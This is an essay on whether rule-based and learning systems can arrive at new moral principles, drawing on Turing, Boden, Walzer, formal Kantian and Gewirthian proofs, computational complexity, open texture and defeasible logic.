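# Can Rule-Based Systems Generate New Moral Principles?

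## What counts as a new moral principle

A moral principle is a general statement of which features of actions make them right, wrong or required. "Do not lie" is one, and so is the utilitarian claim that people should do whatever brings about the most happiness. Philosophers have argued for centuries about where such principles come from, and since the first plans for general-purpose computers, people have argued about whether a machine that works by rules can originate anything. Both debates bear on whether a rule-based system can arrive at a new moral principle or can only apply and recombine what people gave it. The answer matters to anyone who builds machines that make moral judgments, because the principles people now hold have gaps and quite possibly mistakes, which a machine that could only repeat those principles would reproduce.

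Some terms have different meanings in moral philosophy and computer science. Mróz (2025), in *Morality of Artificial Agents*, gives the example of "value", which is a claim about the good in moral philosophy and a parameter in computer science. The meaning of "rule" varies about as much. In computing, a rule usually specifies what to conclude or do when a case has certain features. A moral principle can serve as such a rule, but many rules, such as those for sorting a list or choosing which premise to try first, have no moral content. A verdict is a moral judgment on a particular case, for instance that Anna did wrong when she lied to her bank. A system's vocabulary is the set of features and concepts it can use to describe cases and state rules. A program whose only moral terms are "lie" and "serious harm" cannot represent a broken promise, however well it reasons.

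In the narrow sense, a "rule-based" system reasons with explicit rules that a person could read. In the wide sense, it is any system whose outputs follow from a procedure. This includes neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many learned numbers that nobody wrote as rules.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) drew a similar line for human beings. By "rules of conduct" he meant precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at a red light. By "laws of behaviour" he meant laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Turing agreed that no set of rules of conduct covers every eventuality (a faulty traffic light might show red and green together), but denied that this proves people are not machines. The same caution applies to moral machines. *Rules*, a paper on how people store moral knowledge,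 points out how hard it is to write rules that would produce a skilled pianist or chess master. If moral skill is like that, it would be hard to produce with a system of explicit rules, but perhaps not with one that is rule-based only in the wide sense.

A learning system raises another puzzle because its rules seem both to change and to stay fixed. Turing answered that the rules that completely describe how the machine will react never change, while learning alters more modest rules that hold only for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Anyone who claims that a machine cannot go beyond its rules therefore has to specify which level of rules they mean.

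### Four kinds of novelty

A system might have two rules, "do not lie" and "prevent serious harm". Each is a prima facie duty, which means it holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. Nobody has specified which of the two weighs more. A principle could be new to this system in four ways.

- A newly stated principle follows from what the system already accepts, although nobody had put it into words. "When only two things would prevent a serious harm, a lie and an honest warning, give the honest warning" is an example. The duty to prevent harm requires one of the two, the duty not to lie rules out the lie, and the warning is left.
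- A gap-filling principle settles cases that the earlier rules and judgments left open. A man with a knife asks where his victim is hiding, and nothing except a lie will send him away. The two duties now conflict and the system has no ranking, so "lie when only a lie will prevent a serious harm" adds something that the two rules did not contain. The opposite principle, that one must tell the truth even then, would add something too.
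- A revising principle contradicts a rule or judgment that the system accepted before. "There is nothing wrong with lying to keep a birthday party secret" does this. No serious harm is at stake, so no other duty overrides the duty not to lie, and the old rule condemns the lie.
- A concept-introducing principle cannot be stated in the earlier vocabulary. A salesman tells a grieving widow nothing but truths, which he has picked and timed so that she will buy before she has thought. He has not lied, and the sum is too small to count as a serious harm. "Do not manipulate people" condemns him, and a system that has only "lie" and "serious harm" has no means of formulating it.

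Let K be the accepted rules and judgments, and let P be the candidate principle. If K is consistent and P uses only the old vocabulary, there are only three possibilities: K implies P (newly stated), K implies the negation of P (revising), or K implies neither (gap-filling). Whether a principle introduces a concept is a separate question, and one that does may also fill a gap, as the one about manipulation does, or clash with an older rule. A new word is not enough to introduce a concept. If "white lie" just means a lie that does no serious harm, the old vocabulary already covers it and the term is shorthand.

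The sorting also depends on how strictly one reads the rules. If "do not lie" is an absolute prohibition, then "lie when only a lie will prevent a serious harm" contradicts it and counts as revising. If both rules are absolute, K becomes inconsistent as soon as the man with the knife turns up, and the scheme stops working because a contradiction implies everything in classical logic. So two people who disagree about whether a machine has broken with its rules may disagree about how strict those rules were.

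### New compared with what?

All four definitions compare a principle with what came before it, which can be the system's own inputs or everything people have already said. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to whoever produced it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody had ever had it before. Her examples include the BACON programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed from the 1970s on. Using earlier scientists' data, these programs arrived at Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law. Nearly all of their results were new only to the programs, but one, a more general version of Black's law, was H-creative. If a system got from the two rules above to "lie when only a lie will prevent a serious harm", that principle would also be new only to the system,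 since philosophers were already arguing about lying to a would-be murderer in the eighteenth century.

The right baseline depends on the question. A principle should be compared with the system's own inputs to judge whether the system can go beyond what people gave it, and with the principles people have already proposed to judge whether it could teach them something. The two-rule system's inputs fit on two lines, so checking against them is easy. A language model has learned from a large part of what people have written, so the two baselines are nearly the same, and neither is easy to check.

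Boden also distinguishes three ways of producing a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a space of possibilities defined by a set of rules. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Her example is the chemist Kekulé, who had to give up the assumption that organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

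Newly stated principles come from exploration, while revising and concept-introducing principles mostly come from transformation. Gap-filling principles are harder to classify, because a ranking of two duties leaves both in place but yields verdicts that were not available before. Boden concedes that the border between exploration and transformation is not sharp, since even a trivial change of rule makes something new possible, and adds in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* that the border gets clearer as the space gets better defined. This gives explicit moral rules a small advantage over common morality, where it is often hard to tell whether a change is a minor adjustment or a transformation.

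The BACON programs had instructions to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden reports that critics thought the real achievement of the early scientists was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all. A similar criticism applies to a moral program that receives its cases already described in terms of lies and harms, because its designers have already chosen what matters. An assessment of what the program added should count that vocabulary among its inputs.

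### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The classic denial that machines originate anything comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reproduces the passage, in which she wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to do. She added that it can follow analysis but cannot anticipate truths, and that its purpose is to make available what we already know.

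She was less dismissive than this sounds. In the continuation, transcribed in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she expected that preparing mathematics for the engine would throw the subject "into new lights". Fuegi and Francis's *Lovelace & Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 ‘Notes’* also quotes her suggestion that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a suitable form. A newly stated principle can fairly be described as making available what we already know, so her objection applies to the other three kinds of new principle but not to this one.

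Turing answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by arguing that nobody can be certain their own original work did not come from what they were taught or from following well-known general principles. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us, saying that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated their behaviour hastily or not at all. He thought people who find this odd assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. That assumption is false, so working out consequences can have real merit. A moral principle derived from a set of rules can therefore be new to the people who wrote them.

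Surprise does not show that a principle is new, because it depends on the observer. By Turing's own account, the same machine would have surprised him less often if he had been more careful. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" also describes a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and Turing defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. Every output of that program would be a surprise, but nobody would call any of them original work. Conversely, "lie when only a lie will prevent a serious harm" surprises no one, yet the two rules do not imply it. To find out whether a principle is new, one has to compare it with the baseline.

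Boden's answer to Lovelace is more direct. A computer does only what its program enables it to do, but the program may contain rules for changing its own rules. She cites a team at the University of Sussex who used an evolutionary procedure to develop oscillator circuits in physical hardware and found that they had unintentionally produced a crude radio receiver, which was picking up the signal of a nearby computer monitor. She admits that the result depended on accidents, including a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in, so it is doubtful that anyone could bring about such a change on purpose.

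### Discovery and invention

A principle can be new by every baseline without being correct or binding on anyone. "Lie on Tuesdays and at no other time" may well be new in history, but it is worthless. A program could generate many such principles, which is why Boden includes value in the definition of creativity and expects machines to have more trouble evaluating ideas than generating them.

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985) uses a story to distinguish a principle's correctness from its binding force. Travellers from different moral cultures meet in outer space and have to cooperate, so they temporarily forget their own values and agree on principles. Walzer is willing to assume that there is exactly one right answer to what they should agree on, and that it properly governs their life together in space. But he sees no reason why they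 should have to live by it at home, any more than people who had designed a sensible hotel would have to live in it.

What "new" means also depends on what moral principles are. Moral realists hold that moral truths exist whatever anyone thinks and that people discover them. On this view, only the knowledge of a principle can be new. A machine would have to give people some reason to believe it had found a truth, but it would not have to create anything. Walzer doubts that secular moral discoveries amount to much. When the philosopher Thomas Nagel described not being indifferent to the suffering of others as an objective moral principle, Walzer responded, "I knew that already." Utilitarianism did have strange results, but he says most utilitarians adjust their calculations until the results look familiar again. In his view, the more novel a moral discovery or invention is, the less likely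 it is to make for a plausible argument. This claim rests on few examples, and it would have counted against condemning slavery in a slaveholding society, although Walzer could answer that abolitionists appealed to principles their opponents already professed.

Constructivists hold that people make moral principles, and that a principle is correct if the right procedure leads to it. In John Rawls's version, the parties choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Walzer remarks that one person talking is enough, because the veil removes everything that distinguishes the parties. If so, a program that ran the procedure properly ought to reach the same principles. But Walzer also thinks that such principles have force for us because we took part in making them, or can imagine that we did, and it is not obvious that watching a program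 make them would be a substitute for taking part.

Walzer raises a further difficulty, about procedure, against Jürgen Habermas's proposal that valid norms come out of an idealised conversation. If the philosopher specifies the conditions of the conversation in detail, only a few norms can come out, and he could have written them down himself. If he specifies them loosely, almost anything can come out, including norms contrary to good morals. Designers of rule-based systems face much the same choice. A tighter procedure brings the results closer to being newly stated principles, while a looser one gives people less reason to trust them.

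Anti-realists who think there are no moral facts to find or construct will tend to say that a new principle comes into being when somebody adopts it. On this view, a machine that prints a sentence about right and wrong that nobody has stated before has made a proposal. Whether the machine could also adopt the principle depends on whether it can hold a moral view, which is partly a matter of moral understanding.

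Walzer himself thinks that moral argument is mostly interpretation. People who argue about what is right give competing accounts of a morality they already share, much as judges do with conflicting precedents, and several accounts are usually possible. If he is right, people ordinarily arrive at new moral principles by gap-filling, and a system that could do this well would be doing most of what moralists do.

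### A standard that people could pass

Boden repeats the computer scientist Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of declaring that AI has failed because it does not match the greatest human achievements, which most people do not match either. In ethics, some popular standards for a new principle are so strict that even the greatest human achievements would not meet them. If a new principle must owe nothing to what its author had learned, then Rawls's principles fail, since on Walzer's reading he was modelling values such as liberty and equality that his society already held. The ban on theft fails too, since Walzer, following David Hume, thinks that prohibitions of this kind emerged slowly from many people's repeated experience of the trouble that breaking them caused.

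Even new moral concepts have such a history. Walzer notes that the idea of careers open to talent might not be comprehensible in a society where children inherit their parents' occupations. It takes social change to give people the language to argue about it. If no human moralist could meet a standard of novelty, a program's failure to meet it proves nothing about machines. Anyone proposing a test for programs should first try it on Bentham and Rawls, who should pass, and on the rule about lying on Tuesdays, which should count as new but not as an achievement.

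## Deriving principles from fixed rules

A system that never changes its rules can still work out what they imply. The deductive closure of a set of rules K, written Cn(K), is the set of all statements that follow logically from K. It includes K itself, and further deduction adds nothing to it. The closure is infinite, and most of it is trivial. For example, "do not lie" implies "do not lie on a Tuesday" and "do not lie, or it is raining". A newly stated principle is a member of the closure that nobody had put into words, so a program needs some method beyond logic to pick out the principles worth having.

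### Can a conclusion be news?

According to an old argument, deduction adds nothing to its premises. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes a version from the philosopher Carl Hempel. From "this figure is a right triangle" one can deduce "this figure is a triangle", which only repeats part of the premise. Hempel thought that all deduction works like this, including the proof of Pythagoras's theorem. In his view, the theorem may be psychologically new to us, but its content is already in the postulates.

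One can make the argument precise by defining a statement's information as the set of possible situations it rules out. A valid conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are true, so it rules out no situation that the premises allow. By this definition, it adds no information to the premises.

Jaakko Hintikka called this result the "scandal of deduction" because it makes the purpose of logic and mathematics hard to see. Michael Dummett objected that anyone who accepted the axioms would then already know the theorems, and mathematics would only be a matter of writing them down. People plainly don't know all the consequences of what they accept, which was also Turing's point about surprise.

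Hempel could reply that this is what he meant by psychological novelty. D'Agostino and Floridi think human inattention is not the full explanation. In first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), no mechanical procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows. In the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", such procedures exist, but probably none is fast in every case. If no feasible procedure can extract a piece of information from the premises, it is implausible that anyone who has the premises also has the information.

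They trace the difficulty to what they call virtual information, suppositions that are not in the premises but that a reasoner must make temporarily to reach the conclusion. For example, if a hospital has the rules "before operating on an adult, record the patient's own consent" and "before operating on a child, record a parent's consent", together they imply "never operate without recording somebody's consent". To prove this, one supposes first that the patient is an adult and then that the patient is a child, and reaches the same result each time. Neither supposition is among the rules. The derived principle is more general than either rule, so deduction does not always lead from the general to the particular.

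*Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (D'Agostino, 2013) describes deduction as informative although non-empirical. An ideal reasoner would see every consequence of a set of rules at once. Real reasoners approach this ideal as their computing resources grow, but any reasoner short of it can still learn something new by deriving a principle from the rules.

### An old principle and a new fact

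Rules imply more once somebody adds facts to them. Take an invented case in which chemists discover that the coating inside some food tins is dangerous:

1. Nobody may expose people to a serious risk of harm without telling them. (An accepted principle.)
2. When someone heats food in a tin with this coating, the coating releases a compound that can damage the kidneys. (The new finding.)
3. This risk of kidney damage is a serious risk of harm. (A classification.)
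4. Buyers heat food in these tins and do not know of the danger. (A further fact.)
5. So nobody may sell food in these tins without a warning.

Nobody had stated the duty in line 5 because nobody had a reason to think about the coating. The old principle already implied that if the coating is dangerous in this way and buyers do not know, sellers must warn them. The chemists' finding turned this conditional duty into an actual one. The duty to warn fills a gap in the old principle alone, but it only makes explicit what the principle and the facts together imply. So when two people disagree about whether a machine "went beyond its rules" in deriving the duty, they may really be disagreeing about whether to count facts among its inputs.

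Much of the moral judgment is made in the classification in line 3, which is easy to overlook. A one-in-ten chance of kidney damage is clearly serious, and a one-in-a-billion chance probably isn't. If the accepted principle doesn't set the threshold, somebody has to, and a program that looks it up is applying that person's judgment.

The new principle is also modest, because the harm and the buyers' ignorance make the sale wrong, not the coating itself. If the manufacturer changed the recipe, the duty would lapse. But much of practical ethics consists of modest principles like this, and they are the ones a canning company can use to decide what to do.

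### No "ought" from "is"

The facts cannot yield a new principle without the accepted one. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, and never explain how the second could follow from the first. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, adopt a modern formulation by Daniel Singer, under which no valid argument has only non-normative premises and a "relevantly normative" conclusion.

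The word "relevantly" is there because of examples like one that Arthur Prior published in 1960. Prior infers from "tea-drinking is common in England" that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid, and its conclusion contains an "ought". If the either-or sentence is not really a moral claim, Prior can use it as a non-moral premise, add "tea-drinking is not common in England", and validly conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. One of the two arguments therefore seems to cross from "is" to "ought", however one classifies the either-or sentence.

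Charles Pigden responded in 1989 by proving that if the premises of a valid argument contain no moral words, any moral words in the conclusion are vacuous. This means that one can replace them with any other expressions of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. In Prior's first argument, for example, one can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs". Prior's second argument is not a counterexample, because one of its premises already contains "ought".

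So a machine that has only facts, however many, cannot deduce a moral principle with any content. It also needs at least one premise that contains a moral term. Kim and colleagues consider the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what. It would fill that role, but it is a moral claim and needs its own defence. Defining "wrong" as "harmful" also needs a defence, because it puts the moral content into the definition. The argument leaves open whether moral facts exist and whether people can come to know them by means other than deduction.

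Pigden's proof treats "ought" as an ordinary predicate. Logicians who formalise ethics usually give obligation its own operator and axioms, so readers can check their derivations for the axiom that introduces the "ought".

### Kant's test as a formula

Kant's formula of universal law is an attractive starting point for deriving moral principles because it names no particular act. It requires people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is a person's own principle of action, such as "I will make a false promise to get money". If the formula works, it should be possible to derive specific duties from a purely formal requirement.

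Kim and colleagues write a version of it as a test for action plans, which consist of an action and the agent's reasons for it. Someone wants an item on display in a shop and can get away with stealing it, so she plans to steal it. Call her a, her reasons C and the action A. The plan passes only if

◇ₐP( ∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and the double arrow means that the person takes the reasons to justify the action. In words, she must be able to believe that everybody with her reasons could steal while her own reasons still held and she stole too. She can't, because shops would tighten security and she would no longer get away with it.

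Their ambulance example is closer to a new principle. The plan is to use the siren whenever it would get the ambulance to its destination sooner. If all ambulances did this on every trip, and drivers responded by ignoring sirens, the siren would stop saving time and the plan would fail. The result is a duty not to use the siren just to arrive sooner. Like the duty about the tins, it is a narrower principle that depends on a general principle and a fact, here about how drivers behave.

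The authors supplied the generalisation principle by hand, along with a principle of utility, a principle of respect for autonomy, the action plans and all the predicates. The method produces "test propositions", factual statements that must be true if a plan is to be ethical. The authors suggest that surveys and machine learning could determine whether these statements are true. They also say they only borrow logical notation and define no deductive system, so the method has been described but not implemented as a program.

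The results depend heavily on small choices in the notation. In another example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. Braking passes the autonomy test because it is possible, even if improbable, that the second driver will avoid a collision. A test that used probabilities might give a different answer.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built a working implementation of Kant's formula in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs and searches for parts of them. Singh took an existing logic of obligation and used an automatic search for counterexamples to show that Kant's formula does not follow from it. Singh then added the formula as an axiom, which supplies the system's substantive "ought". The other inputs were a definition of lying (knowingly uttering a falsehood with a goal that requires someone to believe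 it) and the assumption that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody will believe it. Isabelle verified that lying is prohibited. It also verified that joking is permissible when joking is defined as having a goal that does not require belief.

These results cover every maxim that fits the definitions, so they are principles rather than verdicts on single cases. They were not new, because Singh was reconstructing an argument Christine Korsgaard published in 1986. More surprisingly, Kant's formula turned out to be inconsistent when applied to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh reports that the literature does not discuss the need to exclude such maxims.

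A newer system makes a bolder claim. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic that is supposed to derive moral norms without built-in moral intuitions, given enough non-moral background knowledge. The "ought" comes in through a single rule: a maxim is permissible if and only if willing it together with its universal version leads to no contradiction. In the main example Karli wants money to travel and falsely promises to repay Jan. Olson supplies the following facts:

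- Somebody else wants travel money too.
- A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
- People believe such promises only if nobody in their world makes false ones.

In the universal version, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. Then at least one person does so, nobody believes promises any more, and Karli's promise cannot get her the money. But in acting on her maxim, she assumes that it will. This contradiction makes the maxim impermissible.

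The assumption about when people believe promises is much too strong. Read literally, it implies that one false promise anywhere destroys all trust. Karli's own promise would then defeat itself even if the maxim were not universalised, so the proof does not need Kant's test. Olson concedes that "all" and "some" cannot express how promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". Until then, the derivation is weak evidence that universalising a maxim can generate duties from facts.

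### Gewirth's principle in a proof assistant

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth wanted to start from even fewer assumptions than Kant. His Principle of Generic Consistency holds that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being, and he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept this or contradict themselves. The agent's reasoning goes roughly like this. I act for a purpose, so I regard the purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods. I must therefore claim a right to them, and since I claim it only because I am an agent, I must grant it to every other agent.

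Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded this argument in Isabelle/HOL. They wrote the axioms for agency, goodness, freedom and well-being, and interference by hand, and defined a right to something as an obligation on everyone not to interfere with it. They used these to prove Gewirth's principle, and a standard laptop can check the proof in under a second. The principle was already decades old. The new results were unstated premises that Gewirth's argument needed, some of which automated provers helped to uncover.

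The derivation of Gewirth's conclusion uses an axiom that if something is possible and necessarily good from an agent's point of view, then it ought to be realised. It also strengthens "ought implies can" to the claim that if something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which presents the derivation as a case study, calls the problems in Gewirth's argument minor. That seems too generous for the axiom about goodness, because it introduces obligation into an argument that was supposed to start from non-moral premises.

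The formal "ought" operator in this axiom doesn't indicate whose obligation it is, although Gewirth's defenders can say that the "ought" is only prudential, the kind that any agent has to accept about their own ends. Given that it ought to be the case that I have my freedom, the remaining axioms imply that everyone else is obliged to leave me alone. An egoist could agree that she ought to protect her own freedom but deny that anyone else has a reason to care about it. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, so anyone who rejects the conclusion can see which axioms to dispute.

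### Who writes the maxim?

All the Kantian systems judge maxims that someone else has written. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered what a machine would have to do to apply Kant's test and distinguished three readings of it: a plain check for consistency, common-sense practical reasoning, and a search for coherence that resembles belief revision. A consistency check alone is not enough. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) had already suggested adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, each of which a person also has to write.

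Wording the maxim is difficult. Singh gives the example of a maxim to lie for easy money whenever one is called John Doe. Few people have that name, so universalising the maxim would not destroy trust, and the lie passes the test. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims partly to avoid it, but the description of the act can raise the same problem. If Karli murders a rival for a job, one can truthfully say that she "destroys a collection of cells", and under that description the test may permit the murder.

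Whether a system permits a lie can depend heavily on how the maxim is worded. Singh's system proves that one may lie to the murderer at the door, but it follows Korsgaard in assuming that he is hiding his intentions, which makes the maxim one of lying to a liar. Korsgaard accepts that her argument does not cover a murderer who announces his intentions, and thinks that one should then refuse to answer. The argument may also fail to cover a murderer who stands at the door with a knife, since he has more or less announced his intentions.

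A program could perhaps write every possible maxim and keep the ones that pass the test, but it would then keep John Doe's maxim and countless others like it. Excluding them would require criteria for which circumstances are morally relevant, and providing those criteria is a large part of what one would want a new moral principle to do. Speed is a smaller problem, although even twenty yes-or-no features, each of which a maxim may require, exclude or ignore, give 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) sets of circumstances for every pairing of an act with a goal.

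### How much a machine can work out

Even with the rules and the maxim in place, it may be impossible to work out what follows from them. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies the standard distinctions of decidability and tractability to moral theories. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve it in every case. A decidable problem is tractable if some algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.

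For rules that use "all" and "some", a systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if one follows. If none follows, the search may run forever, and no general method can tell when to stop. Under Olson's rule, a maxim is permissible only if no contradiction follows, so permissions are harder to establish than prohibitions. Olson's three worked examples are all prohibitions. For a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient, Olson says that no contradiction would arise but does not prove it. By default, the system treats a maxim as impermissible if nobody can prove it permissible, so a program that had to stop searching early would tend to forbid too much.

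When rules only combine yes-or-no features, a program can always determine whether a principle follows from them, but it may take too long. The simplest method is to check every combination of features. At a billion combinations a second, this takes about 37 years for sixty features and about 37,000 years for seventy. Better methods avoid most of this work in many practical cases, but no known method is fast in every case.

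Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion is fair if "perfect" means finding the correct answer to every problem a moral theory poses. But the limits concern the worst cases, and they apply to people as well. Gewirth's argument uses a logic for which no general decision procedure exists, and Isabelle still checks it in under a second, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

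D'Agostino and Floridi suggest a way to work within the limit. They rank deductions by how many nested suppositions they require, and show that for yes-or-no rules the search stays tractable at any fixed depth. Deriving the hospital's principle about consent takes one level of nesting. A designer could set a maximum depth and have the program list the principles it finds up to that depth. The rules would still commit the hospital to deeper principles that neither the program nor the staff had found.

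## Extending rules to cases they did not foresee

Deduction helps with a new case only if the rules already settle it. People write rules with certain cases in mind, and eventually a case comes up that they did not foresee. It may be unclear whether the rule covers it, or the rule may clearly cover it but give an answer nobody wants. Either way, the rule needs an addition, which a rule-based system must either find itself or get from people.

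### Open texture

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart later described legal rules as having "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In 1945 Waismann had asked what people would say about a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size. The word "heap" is vague because it already has borderline cases, whereas "cat" has hardly any but could acquire them. A stricter definition of "cat" would not prevent this, because the words in the definition could acquire borderline cases too.

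Hart thought lawmakers could not avoid this, because they cannot foresee every case and so have not decided what they want in the rest. When an electric toy car turns up, someone has to choose between a quiet park and the children's fun, and that choice yields a principle that fills the gap. People often respond to such doubts by writing stricter rules, but Furlan reports in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that Hart thought this response rested on a misunderstanding of how rules can work.

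An ambulance on its way to an injured person is clearly a vehicle, so the rule bans it from the park, yet it should be let in. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses this case along with one about a rescue robot that must never allow a human being to come to harm. Taken literally, the robot's rule might make it stop a bystander who is cutting open a victim's throat so that the victim can breathe. A program that looked for doubtful words would catch the toy car but not the ambulance, which clearly meets the rule's condition.

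Storing the purpose of each rule would help in some cases. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart, imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. If the rule exists to protect pedestrians, keeping the truck out serves no purpose. But the ambulance does endanger pedestrians. To let it in, one has to weigh that danger against the injured person's need, and the rule's purpose does not include this comparison.

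### Going on in the same way

Past decisions can fit several different rules, so they do not settle how to treat new cases. Suppose a park keeper has turned away two hundred cars, lorries and motorcycles. These decisions fit "keep out vehicles", but they also fit "keep out anything with an engine" and "keep out anything heavier than a person". If ten kinds of object remain undecided, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways of sorting them into allowed and forbidden, all consistent with the keeper's past decisions.

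Ludwig Wittgenstein showed that the problem arises even when a rule contains no vague words. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil who has learned to add 2 continues the series correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, thinking he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke developed the example in 1982 with an invented operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For someone who has never added numbers that large, every past answer fits both addition and quus. She may say that she had the rule for addition in mind, but the words of that rule could also have a deviant meaning.

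Kripke argued that a program does not escape the problem. Its code seems to determine what it will print for 68 + 57, but real machines break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer meant the machine to do. So a program may produce a definite output in every new case, but that output may not be what the rule requires. A neural network trained on the keeper's two hundred decisions would sort all ten new kinds of object, but how it sorted them would depend partly on how its designers built it.

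If no fact settles what a rule means, the distinction between newly stated and gap-filling principles is also in doubt, because "K implies P" presupposes that the words in K have a settled meaning. The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein appeals to a community's agreement in practice about what counts as applying a rule correctly. Even if this doesn't answer the sceptic, people may still judge whether an extension is new by comparing it with how the rule's users ordinarily apply it. Furlan draws the stronger conclusion that people's understanding of a practice always includes more than any rule they could formulate, which would make it doubtful that anyone can codify morality.

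### Defaults and priorities

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. This makes exceptions awkward, because anyone who accepts "all vehicles must stay out" and then adds "this one may enter" has contradicted themselves. Defeasible logics give up this property. A defeasible rule, or default, supports its conclusion unless something defeats it, and a priority determines which of two conflicting rules wins. Here is a small system for the park:

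- R1: If something is a vehicle, it must stay out.
- R2: If a vehicle is on its way to an injured person, it may enter.
- Priority: R2 beats R1.

With R1 alone, the system keeps the ambulance out. If somebody adds R2 without the priority, both rules apply and their conclusions conflict. A cautious system then draws neither conclusion, while other systems return two alternative sets of conclusions. With the priority, the ambulance may enter. A further rule could reverse the verdict again, such as one that beats R2 whenever a road outside the park is just as fast. None of this takes much computation. Szabo and Modgil cite a result showing that, in one such logic, the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the rule set.

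In this example, a person wrote both the exception, R2, and the priority. Some systems work out priorities by preferring the more specific rule, and R2 is more specific than R1 because it covers only some vehicles. A person using such a system doesn't have to write the priority but still has to write R2.

The system could also derive the exception from more general duties. If it ranks "save people from death" above "protect people on foot from traffic", and is given the fact that the injured person will otherwise die, it can infer that the ambulance may enter. The exception is then a newly stated principle, but the ranking has become an input. It is also a bad ranking, because applied strictly it would let the ambulance drive through a crowd and break a dozen people's legs.

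W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who introduced the idea of prima facie duties, saw no general rules for estimating their weight. In his example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, someone can keep a promise to meet a friend or avert a serious accident, but not both. Ross assumed that any well brought-up person would avert the accident. The entry adds that calling the duty to avert it "stronger" only restates the conclusion that it overrides the other. If so, a priority in a program records somebody's judgment without giving the reason for it. The program does extend that judgment, however, by applying it to later cases that the person never considered.

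Exceptions also differ in whether the original duty keeps any force. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend to avert an accident still had a reason to keep it, and probably owes the friend an explanation. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy points out that a player in a game of liar's poker has no reason to avoid lying, because lying is part of the game. A system that could only rank duties would treat every bluff as a justified but regrettable lie. A system therefore also needs rules that cancel other rules. In John Horty's logic of defaults, a reason can have force in one context and lose it in another, and general principles explain when this happens.

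### When people allow exceptions

People readily make exceptions to rules, even in situations they have never met before. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2022) studied this in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, using the rule against cutting in line. They asked participants whether it was acceptable for people to skip a queue in various scenarios at a deli, at an airport or outside a bathroom. The answers depended on the details, so participants were not treating the rule as absolute. The researchers modelled the answers as preferences that shift with features of the scenario. Such a model can predict judgments about queues, but the researchers chose the features it uses.

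In *When to Make Exceptions*, Zhijing Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) turned such scenarios into a test for language models. Besides queues, the test covered interference with other people's property and a rule against cannonballing into a swimming pool. It scored models on how well they predicted what most human participants had said. The best method led the model through questions about what the rule was for, who would gain or lose if someone broke it, and whether the gains outweighed the losses. This method beat seven existing models by 6.2 points on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

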